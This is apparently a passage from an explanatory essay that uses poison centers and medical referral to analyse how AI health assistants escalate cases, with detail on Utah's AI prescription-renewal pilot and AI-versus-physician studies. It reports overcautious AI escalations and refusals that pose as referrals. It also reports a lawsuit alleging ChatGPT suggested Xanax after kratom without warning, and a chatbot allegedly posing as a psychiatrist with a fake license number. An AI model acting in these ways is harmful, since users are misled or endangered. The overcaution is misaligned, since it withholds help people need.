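A poison center's telephone log shows how many calls it took, but not whether the advice was right. A parent who is told that a child can stay at home usually won't call again. Unless somebody checks, the center won't know whether the child stayed well or became ill and went to a hospital that never contacted the center.

### How a center checks its own advice

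The most direct check is to call back. If a substance could still cause symptoms, the specialist phones the family later and, if necessary, keeps calling until the symptoms have gone. These calls inform the center and also protect the child, because the specialist can change the advice while there is still time to act.

A callback also makes it safer to keep an uncertain case at home. Suppose again that a missed danger is seven times as bad as a needless referral. Suppose too that a callback is a tenth as much trouble as a needless referral and catches eight in ten dangers in time. For a caller with a 10 percent chance of danger, the expected costs are:

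- 0.90 for a referral,
- 0.70 for staying at home without a callback,
- 0.24 for staying at home with one (0.10 for the call, plus 7 × 0.10 × 0.2 for the dangers it misses).

With these numbers, a callback is the best choice for anyone whose chance of danger is between about 2 and 37 percent. Without callbacks, the center would have to refer everyone above 12.5 percent. But a callback works only if symptoms appear early enough. A child who has drunk too much acetaminophen syrup may seem well throughout the period when the antidote works best, so a callback can't replace the blood test.

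Poison centers don't call everyone back. The American national database has separate outcome codes for cases that staff didn't follow because they judged the exposure nontoxic or expected minimal effects at most. The statistic that about 83 percent of exposures did little or no harm is therefore based partly on predictions rather than observed outcomes. Those predictions are probably good, since families can call again if a child gets worse.

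Other checks rely on written records. The World Health Organization's *Guidelines for establishing a poison centre* (2020) include a list of what to document about each enquiry, a sample procedure for answering enquiries, a sample form for assessing how a specialist handled a call, and a questionnaire for users. The form and the questionnaire can give different results. A caller may be happy with a kind specialist who gave the wrong advice about a child, while a reviewer will notice that the specialist never asked for the child's weight. The reviewer can notice this even when the child was unharmed, which is useful because serious harm is too rare for a center to learn from those cases alone.

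When every center codes its cases the same way, the combined records can reveal things that no single center would see. The panel that set the acetaminophen threshold, for example, used them to count deaths among young children, which are too rare for one center to learn from. However, the database covers only people who contacted a center, and the doses are mostly what callers reported.

Comparing the first decision with what happened later can also show which cases a first tier gets wrong. *Management of pharmaceutical and recreational drug poisoning*, the French guideline, describes a study of 2,227 poisoned patients that compared where emergency staff first planned to send them with the hospital unit where they ended up. Staff tended to overestimate severity when they lacked information about the poison, and to underestimate it when the patient had taken antipsychotics, anticonvulsants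 or heart drugs. A center can use a result like this to decide which drugs need a lower threshold or an extra question.

### How a person earns the right to answer alone

New specialists train for months before they answer calls alone. With enough experience, they can take a national certification exam, and they must renew the certification periodically. Poison information providers answer only the simpler calls, under supervision, so independence depends on both the person and the kind of call.

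The exam and the supervised calls test different abilities. An exam can show that somebody knows the toxic dose of a drug, but a supervisor has to listen to real calls to learn whether that person remembers to ask about a second drug. The Oxford trial suggests that an AI model could do very well on exams and still not be ready to work alone.

A company can replace the model behind an assistant overnight, whereas a trainee who qualifies in June is much the same person in July. Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, warns that vendors may make large changes to an AI tool without the scrutiny it first received, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. It would make sense to repeat at least part of the testing for every new version.

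### Whether poison centers work

These checks can show that a center follows good procedures, but not that it makes patients better off. The evidence for that depends on how "better off" is defined.

There is fairly good evidence that centers prevent unnecessary hospital visits. The French guideline cites several studies in which calls to a center avoided emergency visits, admissions and tests. The Rutgers review is consistent with this, since it found that about 65 percent of the young children probably could have stayed at home. But it did not compare these families with similar families who had called. Some of the parents might have gone to the hospital whatever a specialist told them, and a specialist on the telephone might have sent in some of the children whom toxicologists, working later from hospital records, judged safe to stay at home. Calls might therefore have prevented fewer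 than 65 percent of the visits.

The evidence that centers reduce illness and death is much weaker. The French panel found no conclusive evidence on this or on whether centers help identify the poison. It thought a center's advice could shorten hospital stays, probably because the center recommends discharge earlier than the doctors would have chosen. Earlier discharge saves money, but it doesn't mean the patient recovered faster.

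Weak evidence is common in this field. About 70 percent of the French panel's recommendations rest on expert opinion because studies were missing or inadequate. But randomized trials in poisoning are possible. The panel cites one with 876 patients that found no benefit from washing out the stomach, a treatment that decades of practice and good sense had also supported.

A trial of poison centers would be harder to run. The service is free and available throughout the United States, and few people would agree to let chance decide which parents could call it. Serious harm is also rare, so the trial would have to be very large. If one in 1,000 exposed children would be seriously harmed without a center, and a center halved that rate, a trial would need about 47,000 children in each group to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

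Researchers could more easily randomize smaller changes. They could advertise a poison center's number in randomly chosen towns and compare emergency visits, or vary how soon specialists call back. An AI company could run such experiments faster than a poison center because it has far more users. It could test the wording of a referral or the timing of a follow-up message without denying anyone care.

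### Referrals that nobody completes

Even a correct referral doesn't help a patient who doesn't go. A family doctor who refers someone to a dermatologist may hear nothing for months because the patient decided not to go, the clinic never offered an appointment, or the specialist's letter was lost. If the doctor doesn't find out which happened, the case looks finished.

Suppose 30 percent of the people a first tier refers never go, whether or not they are in danger, and the second tier catches 95 percent of the dangers among those who do go. Then of every 100 people in danger whom the first tier refers, about 66 get the help they need. About 30 of the other 34 never went, so improving the second tier would help few of them.

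Patients who don't turn up get no benefit from referral, but they make no needless visits either. The benefits and burdens of referral therefore shrink by the same 30 percent, and the threshold for referring stays the same. A second tier that overlooks dangers is a reason to refer fewer people, but when patients miss appointments, the first tier should concentrate on getting them there.

A clinic can follow up on a referral by booking the appointment instead of recommending one, and by contacting anyone who misses it. A shared system like Los Angeles County's e-consults also helps the specialist's answer get back to the referring clinician, because an unanswered question would be easy to spot. Most chatbots have none of these safeguards, so after telling the user to see a doctor, they receive no report of whether the user went or what the doctor found.

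### Utah's AI prescription renewals

An AI system in Utah is going through something like a new specialist's training. Doctronic, which offers a medical chatbot and video visits with doctors, built an AI that renews prescriptions for people already taking a drug. State rules didn't allow for this, so the company signed an agreement with Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can relax rules for a limited trial. The system went live in January 2026.

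The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). A renewal works as follows:

1. The patient proves their identity and sends a photograph of the pill bottle or its label.
2. The system checks a prescription network for anything more recent. If the dose or schedule has changed, a human clinician takes the case.
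3. The AI asks what the drug is for, how well it works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, new illnesses and recent laboratory tests.
4. If clinical guidelines support a renewal, the AI approves 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. If the case is complicated or the information conflicts, it passes the case to a physician.

The AI can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can send any renewal back to one.

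The agreement reduces the doctors' supervision in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month |

The state has since made it harder to leave phase 1. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, doctors must now check 250 prescriptions in advance for each group of medications, and the office must approve the move out of phase 1. This was sensible, because the original list had 192 drugs and 250 prescriptions would have averaged little more than one per drug. An AI that had mostly renewed allergy pills could have gone on to renew blood thinners without a doctor checking first. If the groups are the nine classes in the published list, doctors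 will now check at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance. The state also removed two drugs from the list, the sedative butalbital and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

### The first five months

The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and escalated the other 28 percent. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the reviewing physician agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest. A second physician reviewed those cases and agreed with the AI on most of them, so at least one of the two physicians approved 97 percent of the recommended renewals.

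Physicians agreed with 69 percent of the AI's escalations and thought the other 31 percent were too cautious. So out of every hundred requests, the first physician agreed with the AI on roughly 85, would have wanted more information on 6 or 7 that the AI was ready to renew, and would have renewed about 9 that the AI escalated.

The 91 percent agreement rate is a fairer measure than the 97 percent, because a second physician who sees only the disputed renewals can reduce the number of disagreements but can't add any. If that physician had also reviewed the renewals the first had approved, they would probably have doubted some of those too. Doctors often disagree about such cases, and the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, notes that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as with each other.

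The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has started an independent evaluation. A more basic limitation is that the physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so their agreement with the AI can't reveal what was missing or wrong in that information. If a patient forgot to mention fainting twice last week, the AI and the physician could agree on the renewal and both be wrong, much like the Denver hospitalists who relied on a colleague's faulty account.

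About three months in, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Using the company's analyses, the office rated the risk in the reported disagreements between the AI and its supervisors as minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence that patients benefited.

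Doctors' organizations have criticized the program. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after it was made, and in April it asked the state to suspend the program. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) refused because a physician was still reviewing every refill. That is a good answer for phase 1 but doesn't cover the later phases, which the American College of Physicians opposes. The College points out that a refill request can be an opportunity to notice that a patient's condition is getting worse. The AI does ask about symptoms, so the question is whether it notices such changes as often as doctors do, including busy doctors who renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient.

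After seven months the pilot was still in phase 1. Its first term ran until October 2026, and any extension required a new decision by the state. Meanwhile, Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that the program has grown to include pilots by three other companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that two large health systems have signed on.

Nolla's AI diagnoses mild acne and prescribes creams for it. This is a bigger step than renewing an existing prescription, and the terms are stricter. At first, two independent physicians must approve every prescription. To move past this stage, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95 percent of the time over hundreds of cases and never miss a "hard stop", such as pregnancy. Doctronic's 91 percent would not have met that standard, although the two tasks differ.

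### What a few hundred reviews can show

Suppose the doctors review 250 renewals and find no dangerous ones. The true rate could still be more than 1 percent. If 1.2 percent of renewals were dangerous, the chance of seeing none in 250 would be 0.988^250, or about 5 percent. As a rule of thumb, after n cases without a failure, you can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. For 250 cases that is 1.2 percent, and for 1,250 it is 0.24 percent. To show that fewer than one renewal in 10,000 is dangerous, doctors would have to check about 30,000 and find no dangerous ones.

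The first 250 reviews are still useful because they would quickly reveal an AI that got one case in ten badly wrong. They can't rule out rare mistakes, but neither can a new specialist's supervised calls. The difference is that a specialist would make a rare mistake once or twice a year, while a popular AI could make the same one every day.

The monthly samples in phase 3 are worse at finding rare errors. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 renewals in a month and two are dangerous. A random 10 percent sample has a 19 percent chance of including at least one of them, and a 5 percent sample has about half that chance. Reviewers could improve the odds by also checking cases with known risks, such as patients who take blood thinners or have several new symptoms. They would still need the random sample, because the AI may be wrong about which cases are risky.

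In Phase 3, Doctronic would therefore depend heavily on others to report harm. The agreement requires it to report any adverse outcome "of which Participant becomes aware". The state says that the company's doctors follow up with patients as needed, and a patient who has a bad reaction might well complain. But a patient who collapses and goes to the nearest hospital may never tell Doctronic, and the emergency doctor may not know that an AI renewed the prescription. Sending every patient a short message two weeks after each renewal would cost very little and catch some of these cases.

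### How an assistant could estimate its misses

Most of the feedback an assistant could easily get would come from the second tier, which sees only the people the assistant refers. In the earlier example, the assistant took 1,000 questions and referred 49 of the 50 people with a serious problem, along with 266 others. The second tier would report 49 good referrals and 266 unnecessary ones, but nobody would report the serious case that the assistant failed to refer.

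If those reports were the only feedback on an assistant, it would appear never to miss anything and to be far too cautious. Its designers would raise the threshold for escalation, complaints would fall, and nobody would see the extra misses. Utah's first phase avoids this because doctors check the renewals as well as the escalations. But Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more after seeing how often it was overcautious. That may be reasonable if somebody also measures how the extra approvals affect patients.

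To estimate its misses, an assistant would need a record of each case with at least the following.

| What to record | What it helps to find |
|---|---|
| The facts the user gave, and the questions nobody asked | Whether a miss came from missing facts or bad judgment |
| The advice, the rule or score behind it, and the version of the model | Whether a particular rule or update is causing misses |
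| Whether the person followed the advice | Referrals that nobody completed |
| What the second tier found | Needless referrals |
| How the person was after a fixed time, including people who stayed at home | Missed dangers |

The last row takes the most work, but the assistant doesn't have to follow up everybody. Suppose it takes 100,000 questions and performs as before, keeping 68,500 people at home and missing 100 serious problems among them. If it follows up 2,000 of those people at random, it should find about three misses. Each person in the sample represents about 34 people, which gives an estimate of 103 misses. But with only three misses in the sample, the real number could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 300. Following up 20,000 people would narrow the range to roughly 65 to 145.

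An assistant could send 20,000 follow-up messages in a minute, while a poison center couldn't make 20,000 extra calls just to produce a statistic. A message such as "How is Sam now? Has he been sick or unusually sleepy?" would also work as a callback, since a worrying answer could lead straight to a referral. The assistant would need permission to contact people later, and a person should phone those at most risk.

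The assistant shouldn't assume that people who don't reply are well. Most have probably just lost interest, but someone in intensive care won't reply either. If half of the 2,000 people replied and the sickest were the least likely to, the estimate would be too low. Staff could correct it by phoning a small random sample of those who didn't reply. Linking to hospital records, with the user's consent, would be better still, because it would identify people who went to hospital whether or not they replied.

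Finding a miss should also reduce how much the assistant may do alone. In Utah's newer pilots for diagnosis and treatment, the company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and doctors then go back to reviewing every case the AI handles, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Similarly, a poison center would have a supervisor go back to listening to a specialist's calls after a grave mistake.

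## Where the comparison with medicine fails

Utah has doctors check an AI's prescription renewals because it expects them to catch the AI's mistakes. Referral for lack of knowledge depends on the same expectation, since there is little point in passing a question to someone who knows less. A few years ago nobody needed to argue that human experts knew more than an AI, but now it is doubtful. An AI assistant also differs from a poison center nurse in whom it serves, how many people it reaches and who is responsible for its advice.

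### When the model knows as much as the doctor

*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) compared OpenAI's o1 model with two senior physicians on the written records of real patients from a Boston emergency department. Other physicians graded the diagnoses and mostly could not tell which came from the AI. For patients who had just arrived, o1 named the right diagnosis or something very close in 66 percent of cases, compared with 54 and 48 percent for the two physicians. Its lead over the better physician shrank from 11 percentage points at arrival to 4 at admission, when everyone had more information. *Science* published the study in 2026, and Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports 67 percent for the model and 55 percent for physicians.

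Other comparisons also favor AI, though some put the doctors at a disadvantage. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reports that Microsoft's system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians. The test was a controlled simulation, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026). Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) explains that in one comparison with the system, the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. These first-tier doctors therefore couldn't refer cases to specialists.

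The results also depend on the model. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared models and physicians on primary care cases. Claude Opus scored 86.6 out of 100 for its choice of initial treatment, GPT 73.2, Gemini 62.9 and the physicians 61.2. Physicians taking referrals from Gemini would have been about as good as the assistant, but those taking referrals from Opus would have been worse.

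The gap was much smaller with real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients at a Boston clinic chatted with a Google system called AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A physician watched every chat and never had to stop one. Physicians who didn't know the source rated the AI's diagnoses about as good as the clinic's and its treatment plans about as safe, but the clinic's plans were more practical and cost-effective.

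The clinicians had the advantage of seeing the patient, and many had read the AI's notes. The clinic's staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the researchers excluded pregnancy and mental health problems. The study is good evidence that AI can do about as well as doctors on ordinary complaints, but it provides little evidence about the cases in which a missed referral would do the most harm.

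Andrew Parsons, a physician who studies treatment decisions, argues in *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (The Conversation, 2026) that diagnosis is only half of a doctor's job, and that doctors are still better than AI at the other half, deciding what to do. Tests on written cases don't support the second claim. Besides the primary care result, an early version of o1 had a median score of 86 percent on five difficult treatment cases, compared with 34 percent for physicians without AI. The clinic study supports Parsons a little, since a plan is not much use if the patient can't afford it or carry it out.

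### Doctors working with AI

Even if a model is better than a doctor, the two together might be better than either. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues) tested this with 70 American doctors and a version of GPT-4 that compared its diagnoses with theirs. The model gave its opinion to 27 of the doctors before they answered and to the other 43 afterwards. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors in dermatology answered questions alone, then saw an AI tool's answers, with citations, and could change their own. The table adds an earlier experiment with GPT-4 on the five treatment cases.

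| Task | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing written cases | 75% | 82% (AI second), 85% (AI first) | 87% |
| Dermatology questions | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| Treatment decisions | 34% | 41% | 42% |

AI helped the doctors every time, but they never did better than the AI alone. In the first experiment, the difference between the AI and the doctors using it could be due to chance. The 87.5 percent for dermatology comes from adding up the paper's counts of right and wrong answers.

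In August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in *JAMA* that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, having doctors correct it will probably make care worse. They cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which adding a human improved results when humans were better than the AI and worsened them when the AI was better. If they are right, an assistant that refers a hard question to a doctor may often get a worse answer than its own.

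epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) points out that nearly all the evidence comes from written cases and simulations, and that the essay itself makes an exception for radiology. One of the authors runs an AI clinic company, and another has invested in that company and in OpenAI. Those interests don't make the argument wrong, but they are a reason to check it against the details of the experiments.

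In the dermatology experiment, the AI was wrong in 92 of 736 answers. The doctors were much less accurate overall, but they had been right in 48 of those 92 cases. Someone who could always pick the right answer when the two disagreed would have scored 94 percent, better than the AI alone. After seeing the AI's wrong answers, the doctors gave up 17 of their 48 right ones, 15 of them after judging that a citation supported the AI's answer. They had all written down their own answer first, so that precaution isn't enough.

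A less accurate second tier can therefore be useful if it makes different mistakes from the first tier and the first tier refers the right questions to it. Citations may help identify those questions. The AI was right on 93 percent of questions when most of the doctors who checked judged that a citation supported its answer, and on 66 percent when they didn't. A designer could refer only the second group to doctors, but this wouldn't help if the doctors found those questions just as hard.

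### What a doctor adds besides knowledge

Adam Rodman, who worked on the emergency department study, doesn't think its results mean that AI can replace doctors. In *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026), he describes examining patients, hearing them hesitate, calling other people and looking into what happened. The o1 model received a record that people had produced by doing these things, and part of that record would have been missing if nobody had examined the patient.

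A doctor can also order a scan, prescribe a drug or admit someone to hospital. Chatbots are kept from doing some of these things by law rather than by the technology, as AI prescription renewals in Utah show, but a chatbot cannot feel a swollen abdomen whatever the law allows. AI assistants will therefore still have to refer some people because they lack the means to help, however good their medical information is.

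As models improve, the assistant should change the reason it gives users for seeing a doctor. "A doctor will know more about this" may no longer be true. "You need a blood test, and I can't do one" is a better reason to go, and the user can repeat it to the clinic so that staff know what to do.

Sending a hard question to a specialized medical AI may not help either. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 88 percent on realistic health conversations, while OpenEvidence, which about two thirds of American physicians use, scored 63 percent. OpenAI created the test conversations, and the general models may have seen some test questions in training, so the true gap could be smaller. Still, designers should test a specialized AI before assuming from its name that it knows more.

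### People who cannot reach a doctor

Most fields have no equivalent of the Poison Help line. A person with a legal problem or a failing boiler may have no expert they can call for free at that hour. Even in medicine, many people can't easily see a doctor. Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, encourages patients to use AI partly for this reason. He told Riddle that its advice is "substantially better than nothing" and better than a second cousin's. On this view, an assistant that refers people to a doctor they can't see withholds the best advice available to them.

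The argument is strong, but using a chatbot in the Oxford trial didn't lead to better decisions about where to go for care. The control group could search the web, though, so a person who can't might gain more from a chatbot.

For poisoning, a simpler reply is that people can call a poison center. Drummond, in *Instead of AI, Try Poison Control*, writes for the health system that runs Virginia's Blue Ridge Poison Center, which is free, confidential and open at all hours. The article describes a man in Japan who ate foraged mushrooms after an AI said they were edible, because he didn't want to wait for a botanist's advice. An American caller wouldn't have needed to wait long, unless the line was overloaded, as lines in France are.

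Wachter and Drummond can both be right, because the best threshold for referral depends on what happens to the user afterward. Suppose an expert would answer a question correctly 95 percent of the time, and a user who never reaches the expert would guess correctly half the time.

- If 98 percent of users would reach the expert, a referral leads to a right answer 94 percent of the time (0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.5).
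- If only 30 percent would, it leads to a right answer about 64 percent of the time (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.5).

An assistant that is 80 percent sure of its answer should refer the user in the first situation and answer in the second.

The burden of a needless referral also varies. If a missed danger is 7 times as bad as an ordinary needless referral, and this referral is c times as burdensome as an ordinary one, the assistant should refer when the chance of danger is above c/(7 + c). For a free telephone call, c might be 0.1, which gives a threshold of 1.4 percent. For a day's journey to a clinic and a bill of a week's wages, c might be 3, which gives a threshold of 30 percent.

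Living far from a hospital doesn't justify keeping people with chest pain at home. If missing a serious condition is 1,000 times as bad as a needless visit, even a 0.3 percent chance of one is enough to justify the long journey.

An AI assistant can often both answer and refer. It can ask whether the user could get to a clinic, give its best answer, say how sure it is, and explain which changes in the user's condition would make a visit necessary. This helps most when the user can't get to a clinic that night, though Rodman still discourages people from using AI to triage emergencies.

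### One threshold for millions of people

A nurse who is wrong about a drug's safe dose can mislead only the people who call that nurse. If one question in 10,000 concerns the drug, a nurse who takes 5,000 calls a year would get about 15 such questions in a 30-year career. ChatGPT has 40 million health users a day, so the same mistake could affect 4,000 people daily.

The company can correct the assistant for everybody at once, while the hospitals in the I-PASS trial spent six months teaching doctors a new way to hand over patients. But the company has to notice the mistake first, and even if it finds and fixes the problem within a week, 28,000 people will have had the wrong advice.

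Medicine is also open to shared mistakes, since an error in the 200 mg/kg threshold for acetaminophen would affect every center that follows it. But such a guideline changes rarely and in public, after experts have argued about it, while a new model can change thousands of unwritten thresholds overnight. A company could limit the damage by giving a new version to 1 percent of users first and comparing its referrals with the old version's. In the example, the mistake would then reach about 280 people in the first week instead of 28,000.

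Doctors who use AI may also repeat its mistakes. If an assistant refers a patient to a doctor who consults a similar model, the second opinion is only partly independent. The doctor's opinion can also influence the AI's. Everett and colleagues checked a sample of their cases and found that the AI's list, which was meant to be independent, contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48 percent of cases when the doctor went first, but in only 3 percent when the AI did. To get an independent second opinion, a system has to hide the first one until the second is finished.

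### Refusals that look like referrals

People usually call a poison center about a drug after someone has taken it, and the staff help whether or not the drug was legal. Drummond says the Blue Ridge center doesn't want illegal drug use to stop anyone from calling. An AI assistant gets many questions before anything has happened, some of them from people who mean to hurt someone, so it sometimes has good reason to refuse. A nurse on a poison line seldom has such a reason.

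Deferral should get the user better help, whereas refusing a request because of suspected misuse is meant to keep the assistant from contributing to harm. An assistant may use the same words for both: "I can't help with that. Please speak to a healthcare professional."

Suppose a person has taken two drugs together and asks whether that is safe, and the assistant declines to answer and tells them to see a doctor. If the combination is dangerous, the person needs a warning, but they may assume that the assistant just disapproves of drugs and ignore its advice. If the combination is harmless, they may take the same reply as a sign of danger and rush to hospital. The assistant's designers can also mislead themselves if they count such refusals as successful referrals.

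The Petrie-Flom Center's *Patients Are Seeking Illicit Drug Advice from AI*, by Julia Etkin and Vincent Joralemon, explains that American doctors can't legally prescribe drugs such as heroin but may advise patients who take them, and that medical organizations recommend doing so. Etkin and Joralemon want AI to distinguish similarly between harm reduction, such as explaining how to test a drug for fentanyl, and instruction in making drugs. They think refusing all questions about illicit drugs is harmful because it drives people to less reliable sources.

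| The user's question | A sensible response |
|---|---|
| How do I test a pill for fentanyl? | Answer it |
| Is it dangerous to take these two drugs together? | Explain the danger and give the poison center's number |
| I took both and I can hardly stay awake | Tell the user to call an ambulance now |
| How do I make methamphetamine? | Refuse, and say that this is a refusal |

The hard cases are questions that either a worried user or a reckless one might ask. The parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI in May 2026 over their son's death a year earlier. They allege that Nelson told ChatGPT he felt sick after taking kratom, a plant-based drug, and that it suggested Xanax without warning him that the combination could kill him (Engadget, *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*). OpenAI denies wrongdoing and says the model is no longer available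 (Android Authority, *OpenAI faces grim lawsuit over ChatGPT’s alleged role in teen overdose*).

If the complaint is accurate, refusing to recommend another drug would have been right but not enough. A person who has already taken something and feels ill needs a referral, whatever the assistant thinks of the reason. An assistant should therefore decide whether the user may be in danger separately from whether to supply what the user asked for, and it should never withhold a referral out of suspicion.

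### Who answers for the advice

A doctor who accepts a referral has a legal duty of care to the patient and a license that can be revoked. AI assistants have neither. They also lack the statutory immunity that protects poison centers, as Etkin and Joralemon note. Malpractice standards don't apply to software, and no court had yet said what a reasonable AI system would do. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a court let a product liability claim over a chatbot go ahead, so judges may come to treat bad advice like a defective product.

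Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* counts 33 laws on AI in health care passed in 22 American states in 2026. But when Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) appeared in the middle of the year, none of the roughly 20 bills on liability for harm from AI had passed. One of those bills would stop a developer from escaping blame on the grounds that a doctor failed to overrule its AI. Without such a rule, a company whose AI refers a case to a doctor could pass on its responsibility along with the case.

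Some states have instead used the laws that protect licensed professions. Five states restricted AI therapy chatbots in 2026 (Becker's Behavioral Health, *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026*). Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies in May for practicing medicine without a license, after one of its chatbots allegedly claimed to be a psychiatrist and gave a made-up license number. Nelson's parents make a similar claim about ChatGPT's dosing advice, and also allege defective design, negligence and failure to warn (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*).

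A New York bill would go further by barring chatbots from giving "substantive" advice that only a licensed professional may give, and by letting users sue (Yolin, 2026, *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*). A disclaimer that the chatbot isn't human wouldn't protect the company, according to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*. The bill had advanced in the state senate by March 2026.

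A law like this could make the problem worse by penalizing companies for useful answers but not for unhelpful referrals. A company's safest policy would be to send everyone to a doctor, including people who can't see one. A narrower law could require referrals in specific situations. Six of the eight chatbot laws that states had passed by mid-2026 require companies to detect signs of self-harm and respond, for example by directing the user to the 988 crisis line. Legislators could extend this requirement to other emergencies. They could also give companies some of the protection that poison centers have if they follow published referral rules and report their mistakes.

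Referral can still be a good model for AI while the law is unsettled, but when an assistant decides not to refer a user, there may be nobody who is clearly responsible for that decision. In medicine, a nurse who keeps a patient at home instead of referring them is responsible for the case.

### Asking until the answer is "stay home"

A parent who dislikes a poison center's advice could call back and hope for a different specialist, but few would bother. Putting the same question to another chatbot takes seconds. Suppose each of three assistants correctly refers a person in danger 90 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A person who asks all three has a 27 percent chance (1 − 0.9³) of getting at least one answer that it is fine to stay home, and someone who hates hospitals may well believe that answer. Since models often make the same mistakes, the true chance would probably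 be lower, but rewording the question gives the user more attempts.

Companies also have a commercial reason to make their assistants refer less, since they may lose customers to a competitor whose assistant does. A poison center loses nothing when it sends a caller elsewhere. Nelson's parents allege that OpenAI removed safety measures to keep people using ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son* (2026). No court has decided whether that is true, but any company that earns more when people keep chatting has an incentive to remove such measures.

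Poison centers once had very different thresholds for acetaminophen too, until they agreed on one. AI companies could likewise agree on a list of symptoms and doses that always lead to a referral in the most dangerous cases. A user who asked a second assistant about a child who drank 100 ml of syrup would then get the same answer, and no company would lose customers by being the only one to give it.
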